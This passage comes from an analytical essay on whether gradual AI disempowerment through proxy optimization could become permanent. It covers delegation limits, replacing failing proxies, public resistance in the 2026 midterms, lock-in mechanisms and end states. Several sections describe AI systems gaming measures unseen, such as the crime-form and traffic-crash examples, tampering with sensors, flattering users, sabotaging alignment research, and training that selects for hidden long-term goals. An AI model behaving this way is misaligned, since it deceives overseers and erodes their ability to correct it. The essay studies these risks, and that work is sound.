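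Competition can force firms to delegate control to AI only where the law allows it. Airlines compete fiercely on cost, for example, but they still fly large passenger jets with two pilots because regulators require it. Liability also limits delegation when a hospital or bank would have to pay for an AI system's mistake. It works best when a victim can see the harm and trace it to a particular decision, so it is a poor defence against a slow failure. A firm may also respond to liability by hiring someone to sign off on the AI's decisions without examining them.

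Public resistance is a cruder check on delegation. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* warns that a backlash could produce badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban might slow delegation even if it were bad policy. Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues for federal law to keep decisions made with AI accountable, but Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

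Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in government, the military and critical infrastructure. The committee example suggests that counting humans would not be enough, since all five members were human throughout. A better rule might require three of them to record their votes before seeing the AI's advice. Boudreaux similarly sets out his ideas in his own work before he asks a model anything.

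These brakes are weakest between rival states, because no court or regulator stands above them. States have sometimes limited weapons by treaty, but they needed ways to check that the other side complied. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Nobody has a comparable instrument for predicting how an AI system will behave. Governments might therefore keep people in charge of hospitals and courts while their armed forces delegate more and more to AI.

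Wide delegation could also be good. Davidson would judge it by how well the AI serves people, who already trust doctors and engineers whose work they cannot check. A targeting system that compared every target with recent images might have spared the school in Minab. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them. Boudreaux himself feels that AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can build apps and simulations he could never have made before.

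This view rejects the gap, since a well-aligned system leaves out nothing vital, but it doesn't challenge the premise of reach. People still have to know that the system is aligned, which becomes harder as they delegate more. For example, a hospital can compare an AI system's diagnoses with its doctors' only while its doctors still make their own.

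## Reasons to expect such failures to stay limited

Comparisons like the hospital's let people notice when an AI system does badly, and then correct it or stop using it. The fourth premise, failed correction, is that society as a whole would lose this ability. Critics of the catastrophe stories give several reasons to think it would not. Some of these imply that the harm would stay below an existential level however long the process ran, while others imply only that the harm would take longer.

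### Replacing the measure

The obvious response to a failing proxy is to change it. Neth's results concern a single fixed proxy, and he notes that people could use one proxy while it works, replace it when it starts to do harm, and carry on like this indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a version of this method leads to the best possible state. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as

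(∂u/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly the true value that a small extra amount of resources would add if it went to feature i. At each stage, the proxy contains only the feature with the highest sensitivity and the one with the lowest, and everything else stays fixed. The system therefore moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

Their content-recommendation example shows how this works. Ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and community well-being start at 7 each. Revenue is easy to raise while it is low, so its sensitivity is seven times that of well-being. If the proxy is revenue plus well-being, the system brings both to 5, and total value rises from 16 to 18. The designers then switch the proxy to engagement quality plus diversity, and the total reaches 20, the highest possible. Keeping the original proxy would have led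 to a total of about 14.1.

However, the designers left out community well-being because it was extremely hard to measure, and this method requires them to measure it. Neth objects more generally that the method assumes people can measure every feature when its turn comes, know how much each one contributes to true value, and can hold the rest constant. Anyone who could do all this would have little need for a proxy. A more practical approach is to use several proxies at once and require good results on all of them, but none of them will include something that nobody can measure.

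### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also describes a less demanding strategy, "chill optimization", in which people maximize the best proxy they have, stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether things are improving, not how good they are. This may never lead to the best possible state, or even improve on the starting point, but it limits the losses. OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days.

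It works less well when harm takes time to appear. Suppose the recommendation system, with its original proxy, raises revenue and engagement quality by half a unit each month. Total value rises from 16 to a peak of 20 in month eight, then falls back to 16 by month twelve. If the designers' information about well-being is four months old, they will not see the peak until month twelve, when the whole gain has disappeared.

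People also have to work out why things are getting worse. Crime may rise because of a recession even though a city's policing software is helping, and an economic boom may hide the damage that bad software does. Officials could compare the city with a similar one that doesn't use the software, but once every city uses it, they have no such city left for comparison. Neth adds that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep using a failing proxy. For example, a police force with a statutory target can't drop it just because its officers think it does harm.

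### When the warning is part of the score

Both strategies depend on information, and in Christiano's stories the systems optimize that information. If the reports look good, nobody has a reason to change the proxy or stop.

Donald Hobson, who elsewhere expected very hard optimization to end in a universe of molecular smiley faces, was much less worried about weaker systems. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he imagined AI only a little better than that of 2019. In one of his examples, a system told to reduce crime figures makes the crime report form longer so that fewer people complete it, but people quickly notice and forbid it. In another, a system that runs traffic lights makes drivers go in circles because moving cars don't count as a traffic jam. Hobson thought such a system would need many failures and patches before it found a trick nobody noticed, and that each public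 scandal would make people slower to trust the next system. He expected the result to be neither more powerful nor less aligned than modern capitalism.

Hobson's argument gives a good reason to expect crude failures to be brief. But patching also selects for failures that are hard to see. Suppose there are 20 ways to lower the crime count without reducing crime, and people would notice 19 of them. Once they forbid those 19, any remaining cheating will be the kind they can't see. In Hobson's own example, a traffic system that is punished for causing crashes learns to cause only those that look like someone else's fault. Patching does some good too, because it makes honest methods more attractive by comparison. A police force that can no longer lower its crime count by making the reporting form longer might have to reduce crime by catching burglars.

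Hobson also relied on people remaining better than machines at abstract reasoning about new situations, which was reasonable in 2019 but is much less so now. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to describe what losing this advantage might be like. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without references or advice. Some applicants want to steal the company. Others, the "sycophants", only want to keep the child happy in the short run, even if this harms the child later. A sycophant has no secret plan for the child to discover, and if the child judges applicants by how happy the child feels with them, a longer trial will only make the sycophant look better.

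Similarly, the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude suggest that real users, who are best placed to report a harm, may approve of it until they regret it.

How well correction works therefore depends on whether people have information that the system can't easily influence. People can tell without an official report that they are hungry, that the power is off or that a relative has died, so changing proxies and stopping in time could limit harms like these. Christiano also expects that tampering with sensors would leave traces that even a weaker AI system could recognize for a long time, although he thinks this protection would eventually fail. A gradual loss of influence over society gives people no such direct sign, so these strategies would mostly delay it.

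### Using AI to repair AI

People could try to make up for their own limits by having AI correct the failures. In an exchange with Christiano, Carl Shulman argued that a world of partly aligned AI would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned systems would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo damage, such as the manipulation caused by feeds that maximize clicks. But if people had already lost the power to undo such damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Shulman did allow that the outcome might differ between countries, with AI systems taking over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's AI stayed under human control.

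Davidson makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He imagines millions of AI systems working on alignment, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, during the years that gradual disempowerment would take. He expects one of two outcomes, which he calls basins of attraction. If the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, each generation will help align the next one better. If they are not, the work will stall, perhaps because they sabotage it or because they care only about their reward. If they care only about reward, Davidson thinks people would probably notice, because a system that already had its reward would have no reason to hide what it had done.

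The commenter SoerenMind agreed with Shulman that the world would eventually reach one extreme or the other, but replied that partly aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. Suppose a company rewards a system for research proposals that its scientists find convincing. Being convincing is another proxy, so the system may get better at it without getting better at alignment. Asking AI to solve alignment works if people can check the proposals, but SoerenMind pointed out that supervising AI would then be relatively easy anyway, which is not the situation the catastrophe stories describe.

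People can often check a solution they couldn't have found themselves. For example, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether a proposed method detects it. But this tests the method only on the kinds of flaws they know how to plant.

The claim of instability also needs more than steady progress. Suppose each generation of AI removes half of its predecessor's flaws but, because it is more capable and does more complicated work, it has ten new ones. If a generation has e flaws, the next has

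e/2 + 10,

and the number settles at 20 wherever it starts. That is a stable intermediate state, which is what Shulman and Davidson think unlikely. Two basins appear if well-aligned systems are much better at finding flaws. If they remove 90 percent, the number settles at about 11, while systems too badly aligned to remove any will gain ten with each generation. Even in the good basin, some flaws remain, and whether those are tolerable depends on what they are.

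Davidson considers a version of this when he argues the other side. Alignment might get harder as AI systems become more intelligent and their work more complex, so that even millions of capable researchers would not be enough. Society might also devote a shrinking share of its resources to the problem. Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to him that safe systems may also perform much worse than unsafe ones, in which case competitors may refuse to use a solution that everyone knows about.

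Rohin Shah somewhat expects that, by default, people will solve the problem in Christiano's slow failure, because the story assumes that human reasoning stays as weak as it is now while everything else improves. AI could strengthen human reasoning too. A voter might ask an assistant to trace a politician's claim back to the original data, or to give the best argument against the voter's own opinion. With such help, citizens might notice losses they would miss today.

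This depends on whether companies train assistants to help people find out what is true or to persuade them, which is one of Christiano's pairs of hard and easy goals. Davidson worries that companies that sell flattering systems may deceive themselves about what they are selling. But he also sees reason for optimism, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and this honesty may carry over to other subjects. He adds that employees of AI companies will want truthful systems for their own use, even if their customers don't.

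Of all the objections, this one gives the strongest reason to expect the slow failure to stay limited, because people's ability to detect problems would grow along with the complexity of the systems they oversee. But it requires people to find and adopt good oversight methods before they lose the ability to judge them.

### Public resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that the gradual scenarios described by Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out society's reaction. The scenarios include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that slows it down. People in them lose their jobs and influence without resisting, although history suggests they would organize. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.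 Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than the Luddites. Hollywood screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection against AI.

Jedlička also argues that people may act before the technology arrives. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they could react politically, strongly enough to redirect or stop its development. He calls this a *social singularity*, in contrast to the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. Bank runs work similarly. If depositors believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound.

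The criticism is somewhat overstated. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses resistance but predicts that lobbying, propaganda and better policing would defeat it. Christiano's slow-failure scenario also includes resistance, though he expects it to be poorly directed. The disagreement is about whether resistance would be strong enough and aimed at the right thing.

The US midterm elections of November 2026, an early test, leave little doubt that AI as an issue can mobilize people. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for regulation, so it has a reason to emphasize the trend, but Max Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026) reported that more than 700 candidates had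 run digital advertisements about data centres. According to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who had taken a hard line on the subject won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which Republicans had long controlled.

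AI's effect on how people voted for Congress is much less clear. In a poll cited in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Was this the AI election?* (2026), fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. At the event Mills covered, a Republican pollster said that AI drove 1 percent of votes. But in another poll, reported in Hiscott and Hendrycks's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. These figures are compatible because a voter can consider many issues major but only one most important.

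Which candidates lost is also weak evidence. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign groups lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records that favoured faster AI adoption. But Republicans in Congress generally leaned toward supporting data centres, and the whole party did very badly in the election.

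Resistance may still have large effects. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) notes that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. That could slow the spread of AI considerably, but it wouldn't change what any system optimizes. A chatbot trained on approval will flatter people just as much wherever its data centre is, and Casey Newton warned that companies can move data centres to other states or countries, or even into space (summarized in Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026).

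Voters targeted data centres, which they could see. They complained about electricity bills and water, which are real problems, but many seemed to have a broader concern. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said people felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". That is close to the loss in Christiano's slow failure, and a ban on data centres is a poor measure of whether people have regained any control. The campaigns were also optimizing a proxy. Tech Oversight says they test messages in polls before paying for advertising, so the prominence of data centres shows that the subject wins votes, not that anyone has found the right remedy. When asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, Mamo said he didn't think they had a robust set of answers yet.

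Better-targeted laws may follow. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) found little agreement among the Democrats who would have to write it. Opponents of such legislation have also organized. Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors, announced about $100 million in backing in 2025 and has supported candidates from both parties. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year, but the national policy framework that the White House released in March 2026 focused on overriding state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

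The midterms therefore support both Jedlička's claim that people will not remain passive and Christiano's expectation that their efforts will be poorly directed. So far, resistance seems more likely to cause delay than to limit the harm. But one election in one country can't settle the matter. Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, and if even one region kept people in charge, that could limit the damage.

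He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He grants that the examples of societies escaping earlier technological traps come only from those that survived, and that none of them faced machines that could outthink them. He regards the outcome as indeterminate, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks disempowerment is inevitable but doesn't show that it is unlikely.

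### Whether slow harm leaves time

Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problem begins to appear, because its slowness would give people years to study it as it developed, probably with help from powerful AI. If everyone faced absolute disempowerment, everyone would also have a very strong reason to prevent it. If an AI system or a small group of people seized power instead, the danger might become obvious only when it was too late, and those responsible would fight any attempt to stop them.

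That reason is weakest in the case that matters most here, where people lose only their share of influence. They may be getting richer, and they have no personal emergency to respond to. Davidson acknowledges that elites might fail to act because they would not expect to die and the loss would mostly concern what humanity does with the distant future. He also thinks AI advisers are less likely to warn people that the future will fall far short of what it could have been than to warn them that everyone will die.

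Even slow change may take little calendar time. Christiano told Shulman that the period in which people could still prevent the disaster might look quite short to an observer, because he expected the most dangerous AI to arrive just before an explosion of technological progress. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, four years' worth of progress at the old rate would occur during one two-year Congress. Congress has been slow to regulate technology even when it had more time. Newton pointed out that the social media debate that began after the 2016 election never produced meaningful legislation.

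Another objection is that people may see the problem in time but find the solution too risky to adopt. The co-author who replied to Davidson argued that anyone who wants influence in the long run has to survive in the short run, and may have to copy rivals who care only about the present. A country that slowed its military AI could lose a war before it benefited from its caution.

This argument is strong for armies and the industries that supply them, but it doesn't apply to every proxy. A country gains no military strength from chatbots that flatter their users or from feeds that make people angry. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, less divisive rankings only slightly reduced the time users spent on the platforms. A government could require changes like these without waiting for other countries, and a rule that applied to every company would leave none of them at a disadvantage at home.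 Governments that act in time can limit the harm from such proxies. For systems that a country believes it needs to defend itself, a slow decline gives people longer to negotiate, but they would still need an agreement that their rivals would keep.

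## What would make the damage permanent, and how bad it would be

A treaty or law that comes too late to prevent harm may still end it. Suppose people lost control of their society for a century and then regained it, with nothing else lost. That century would be 0.01 percent of a million-year future. So if humanity survives, a proxy failure is existential only if people never regain control, or if losing it leaves them unable to deal with some other danger in the meantime.

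The fifth premise, permanence, therefore requires *lock-in*, a state of the world that people can no longer reverse even if they want to. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord describes losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These include a world without humans, a world without civilization, and a dystopia in which civilization survives with "little or no value".

The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires both a loss of influence and no realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet this test, and neither does handing over control temporarily. Failing to recover by a given date does not prove permanence either, so anyone who claims permanence has to explain why every realistic way to regain influence would remain unavailable.

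In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Greaves considers counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She regards both 90 and 50 percent as reasonable thresholds. If an AI-run society had a 5 percent chance of complete recovery and was otherwise worthless, the expected loss would be 95 percent, so it would count under either threshold. Greaves also imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make its rule permanent. Everyone outside the inner circle still reasonably hopes to overthrow it, although they never can.

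If people have a 1 percent chance of regaining control each year, the loss of control has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. An obstacle to reversal therefore only delays recovery, unless it pushes the yearly chance toward zero and keeps it there.

### Four obstacles to reversal

Clarke wrote his 2020 essay partly because Christiano had not explained why people could never undo the slow failure. He proposed five mechanisms. Three of them, collective action problems, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity, explain why people would keep relying on flawed systems. To explain why the failure would be permanent, he relied on the other two, people's dependence on the AI systems and opposition from those systems. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah also expected lock-in mainly because of those two.

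A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain from restraint but each party loses by being the first to hold back. Clarke's example is a police chief whose department uses crime-prediction software that is biased against people of colour. Without the software, reported crime would probably rise and the chief's career would suffer. Shah questioned the example because people who could choose freely might, on reflection, prefer biased software and less crime to biased officers and more crime. Clarke accepted the point but added that each use of such software may make the next harder to refuse.

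A law that binds every department would solve the chief's problem. Between rival countries, the problem becomes permanent only if the ones that hold back disappear before anyone reaches an agreement, because then nobody is left to restore what they were protecting.

Regulatory capture occurs when the people who profit from a practice gain influence over those who are supposed to regulate it. According to Clarke, Facebook knew that its handling of user data and misinformation had caused problems in the 2016 election, yet it spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019 while regulators were trying to restrain it. Such lobbying delays regulation, but companies have to keep paying for it, and their allies can lose elections. Executives who oppose regulation while profits rise also have a strong reason to change sides once they lose control of their company's systems. It may be too late by then, but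 the cause would be something other than lobbying.

Genuine ambiguity could last longer. Clarke notes that things with clear measurements are easier to argue about. A defender of the new order can point to rising incomes and better health, while a critic may have only a vague sense that life could be better. AI-spread misinformation could make this worse even if nobody believes it, by dividing the attention of people who are trying to understand the problem.

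Ambiguity usually ends when the harm becomes obvious, but in the slow failure that might never happen. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that powerful people might keep a society in the same state indefinitely because they never choose to change it, even though they could. Ambiguity could be enough to cause lock-in in this broader sense. It would not meet the stricter test, because people would still have the means to recover, and a single generation that saw things differently could use them.

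Dependence is the strongest of the four. Clarke compares it to our dependence on electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to modify the grid and refute the research, but they probably wouldn't give up electricity. Giving up AI could be even harder, because once most doctors and lawyers are machines, a society that wants to save money will close most of its medical and law schools.

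*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this loss of skill has a point of no return. Once human institutions lose enough ability, rebuilding it costs more than continuing to delegate, so no institution that responds to ordinary incentives will rebuild it. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach this threshold after 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as letting people contest automated decisions, delay it to between years 25 and 35. These figures follow from the equations he chose, so they illustrate how such a threshold would work but are not evidence that one exists. Even if one does, a government could pay for training that no individual hospital or court would find worthwhile, as governments already do with armies in peacetime.

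The electricity comparison also gives some reason for hope. A country that cannot live without electricity can still replace its coal plants, and a society that cannot live without AI might still retrain its AI systems on a better objective. Dependence makes it very hard to return to a world without AI, but recovery may not require that. It does require people to understand enough to tell a better objective from a worse one. If they lose that understanding too, and can't relearn it from books or AI teachers, dependence could last indefinitely. Otherwise, it causes a long and damaging delay.

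### What the precedents show

Clarke looked for historical cases in which these mechanisms operated. He says the cases are far from decisive evidence and suggests that future work look for ones in which the mechanisms failed to produce lock-in. Without those, the examples can show that lock-in is possible but not how often it happens.

Climate change fits the first three mechanisms well. Companies that burn fossil fuels can undercut those that don't, and scientists did not reach a consensus on human responsibility until the 1990s. Clarke also reports that five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 lobbying to weaken European climate law. But Clarke and Shah both note that the damage is permanent because of physics. Governments can still decide to cut emissions, even if some of the damage will remain. In the slow failure, people would lose the ability to make such decisions, and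 climate change does not show how that could happen.

The agricultural revolution is a better precedent because no law of nature prevented people from going back. Farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard physical labour and a poorer diet, though researchers dispute some of the evidence from skeletons. It spread anyway, because farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours. After a few generations, there were too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and farmers had probably forgotten many of the necessary skills. So competition and dependence can make a change last without anyone planning it.

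But farming outlasted much of the harm it caused. It eventually supported cities and modern medicine, and most people today live far longer than early farmers did. People remained in charge throughout because every field needed workers. The permanent losses fell on the hunter-gatherers whom farmers killed or drove out. If AI systems took the farmers' place, everyone could be killed or driven out as those hunter-gatherers were.

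The colonization of New Zealand is the closest match to Christiano's slow failure. In 1769 only the Māori lived there. At first, trade with the British made them richer, and each tribe had a good reason to buy guns, since those without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had substantial control over the country's future.

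The case shows how a people can gain in absolute terms while losing the power to protect those gains. But the British wanted land and used force to get it, so the case is a poor precedent for a catastrophe in which nobody seeks power. The loss was also not total. Māori have had reserved seats in parliament since 1867, and since 1975 a tribunal has heard their claims about breaches of the treaty, some of which led to the return of land. These remedies are partial, and they depended on Māori appealing to the moral and legal principles of the people who had dispossessed them. An AI system scored on output might have no such principles for people to appeal to.

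Clarke uses Compstat, New York's police management system, to show how much harm a proxy can do. According to a podcast he cites, reported crime in New York had at one point fallen 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. He thinks Compstat may have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, because other reforms that began around the same time could explain the real improvement. That is possible, but those reforms make it hard to tell whether Compstat helped or harmed. He contrasts Compstat with the pressure on academics to publish, which damages research but may still do more good than harm.

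Compstat is a clear example of proxy failure but a weak example of lock-in, because officers talked and outsiders learned what was happening. Clarke worries that tampering by AI would be harder to detect. Shah replied that researchers can inspect an AI system more easily than a human brain, so replacing officers one at a time need not make a police force harder to understand. Another commenter observed that people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. Clarke came to agree with Shah that AI would probably replace individuals first, but he thought competition might later favour institutions whose structure humans find hard to follow.

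### Technical routes to permanence

None of these precedents involves a technology that could prevent all later change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do so. AGI is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.

In Forethought's retelling, a government that dominates the world wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the text and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds all armed robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. The government keeps copies of the AGI in many places to protect it against accidents. As the working systems learn and change, the government can reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing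 back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Such a system could remove people's influence and stop them from rebuilding it, so it would meet the strict test. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could also eliminate many of the usual causes of political change. Rulers might not die, or might choose the values of the AI systems and children that succeed them. Invention would slow once most possible discoveries had been made. If defending territory became much easier than conquering it, rivals could no longer overthrow each other.

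Control might also start out temporary and be extended. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how quickly the government becomes more secure. If it has a 10 percent chance of losing power in every period, it has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly fall eventually, even though the periods keep getting longer. If the chance of losing power halves each period, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 percent, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

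Most of these routes require someone who wants to make their own power or values permanent, which nobody in the slow failure does. But well-meaning people could still lock in a flawed measure. MacAskill suggests that rival countries might want treaties that AI enforces, to avoid the losses of fighting. Suppose such a treaty guarantees each country a fixed share of world output and allows no changes. If output stops reflecting how well people live, the AI will continue to enforce the shares, and reloading the original will not correct the mistake. Settling space could make the damage permanent even if nobody tried to lock anything in. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first can keep them, so companies scored on growth could end up holding most of the galaxy.

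Enforcing a complicated treaty faithfully for thousands of years requires very good control over what AI systems aim for, whereas Christiano's stories assume that engineers can train AI only on things they can measure. People with such good control could probably avoid many proxy failures. They could still write a bad treaty, but the damage would be permanent only if they also made it impossible to amend, and a cautious government could let later generations change it.

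Even some people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the argument. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called his own discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion relied on informal notes by Riedel, who later helped write *AGI and Lock-in*. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* disputes the claim in MacAskill's 2022 book that societies tend to be flexible early on and rigid later. MacAskill expects only about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, to disappear this century. Unlike the historical cases, these technologies make permanence physically conceivable, but nobody has built or tested a system that could enforce it.

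### Four end states

Even a permanent outcome need not be terrible. Clarke lists four possibilities for a world that is partly under the control of proxy-optimizing AI:

1. Humans become so much weaker than AI systems that they slowly go extinct, as many insects do today.
2. AI cures disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
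3. Life is better than today and people have some influence, but their values are only one force among many, and they can use just 1 percent of the resources humanity might have reached in space.
4. People correct the proxies along the way until they capture much of what matters. Life is much better than today, though humanity still falls short of its full potential.

Clarke thinks Christiano had the third in mind but sees no clear reason why it would be the most likely. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how value grows with resources. Some people believe that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, without limit. On that view, using only 1 percent of the available resources loses 99 percent of the possible value, unless AI does something worthwhile with the rest. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a future "mostly-great" if it achieves at least half the value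 of the best feasible one. According to Forethought's summary of the essay, reaching that threshold requires almost all available resources if value grows in proportion to them.

Other people think value levels off. Suppose the value of holding r star systems is r/(r + 1). One system then gives half of the maximum, and each additional system adds less than the one before. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. With 1 percent of them, humanity would be within about a billionth of the maximum. Losing the other 99 percent would hardly matter, and the third end state would be close to ideal as long as people lived well.

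A third group cares mainly about people who already exist or will exist whatever happens. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction is on such views, since they may give no weight to people who will never be born. The table shows which end states would probably count as existential catastrophes if permanent.

| End state | Value grows with resources | Value levels off | Only existing or certain people count |
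|---|---|---|---|
| Slow extinction | Yes, unless AI successors live well | Yes, unless AI successors live well | Unclear |
| Addictive virtual worlds | Yes, if the lives are worth little | Yes, if the lives are worth little | Possibly, if people would otherwise have lived much better |
| 1 percent of resources | Yes, unless AI uses the rest well | Probably not | No |
| Good but below potential | Depends on the share lost | Probably not | No |

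The exceptions for AI successors follow Greaves's point that an impartial observer need not regard humanity's replacement as a catastrophe if the successors were as intelligent and as capable of happiness and suffering as people are. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might not consider extinction bad at all, and would care mainly about whether the AI systems suffered. But people who value self-government for its own sake could consider the second and third end states terrible even if everyone in them was content.

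The virtual worlds could also be either of two kinds of dystopia that Ord distinguishes. According to an EA Forum summary of his typology, a dystopia is "undesired" if none of the people living in it want it and "desired" if most or all of them do. Competition could produce an undesired dystopia by keeping people in virtual worlds that nobody likes. If the AI systems had changed what people want, the dystopia would be desired, and hardly anyone would try to escape.

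### How much power the worst outcomes require

Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that AI systems could gain great power without people losing theirs, which people often overlook. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more influential, but patients also gain years in which to do what they want.

Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose. AI could control what they do without any right to, which he calls *domination*. It could leave them unable to build good lives, which he calls *incapacitation*. Or humanity could lose its say in the direction of civilization, which he calls *disenfranchisement*. Clarke's first two end states involve incapacitation, while the third is mostly disenfranchisement.

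To incapacitate humanity, AI would have to take resources that people need or control people so tightly that they could not live well. Bales argues that systems with modest goals would have little reason to do either. The worst outcomes become plausible if AI systems have enough power to take almost everything, and goals that extend over long periods and large areas and are never fully satisfied. For AI to rule people by force, it would also have to be strong enough to win but weak enough to need human labour or be threatened by human resistance, and force would have to work better than trade. Bales considers the existing arguments that AI would have such extreme power and ambition to be speculative.

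He is writing about AI systems that seek power, but the distinction between modest and unlimited goals also applies to proxies. In one of his examples, a trading system has a narrow goal if it only has to advise within the next minute on whether to make one trade, and a goal about as broad as possible if it has to make as much money as it can, by any means and with no deadline. A monthly crime count is closer to the narrow end, while a company's total profit is closer to the broad end. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by giving scores a limit and a deadline, though competitors may not do the same.

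Bales also mentions but sets aside the possibility that many systems with narrow goals could do together what none would do alone, as a swarm of locusts can strip a region though each eats very little. Critch's production web and gradual disempowerment both work this way, so Bales's argument doesn't rule them out. Neither requires AI to be able to seize power, because people hand it over willingly. But the AI systems would have to end up with so much of the world's resources that people could not live well on the rest, which is a lot to assume if, as Greenblatt expects, feeding everyone becomes very cheap.

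Disenfranchisement could happen with much less harm to daily life. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources and have a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. He suggests that the systems might leave Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that make conquest not worthwhile. The systems might also leave Earth alone if their scores include human survival and comfort, but such scores would not give people a say in what happens elsewhere. Bales leaves open whether this scenario would be disempowerment, partly because that depends on what kind of civilization the AI systems would build.

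## Whether the story needs AI systems that seek influence

People who had lost their say in the direction of civilization might one day regain it. Confusion and dependence on AI could delay them for a long time, but an opponent that works to keep its power could stop them permanently. Part I of *What failure looks like* describes a slow failure in which AI systems get in the way of reform but none seeks power. Part II describes how training could produce systems that do.

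### How training could select for influence

Engineers train a model by repeatedly changing it in whatever way raises its score. When a reader found Part II's argument circular, Christiano gave the example of a capable system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could work out that scoring well in training would help it get them, and so do its task well. Training would then keep the system, even though nobody had rewarded it for wanting paperclips.

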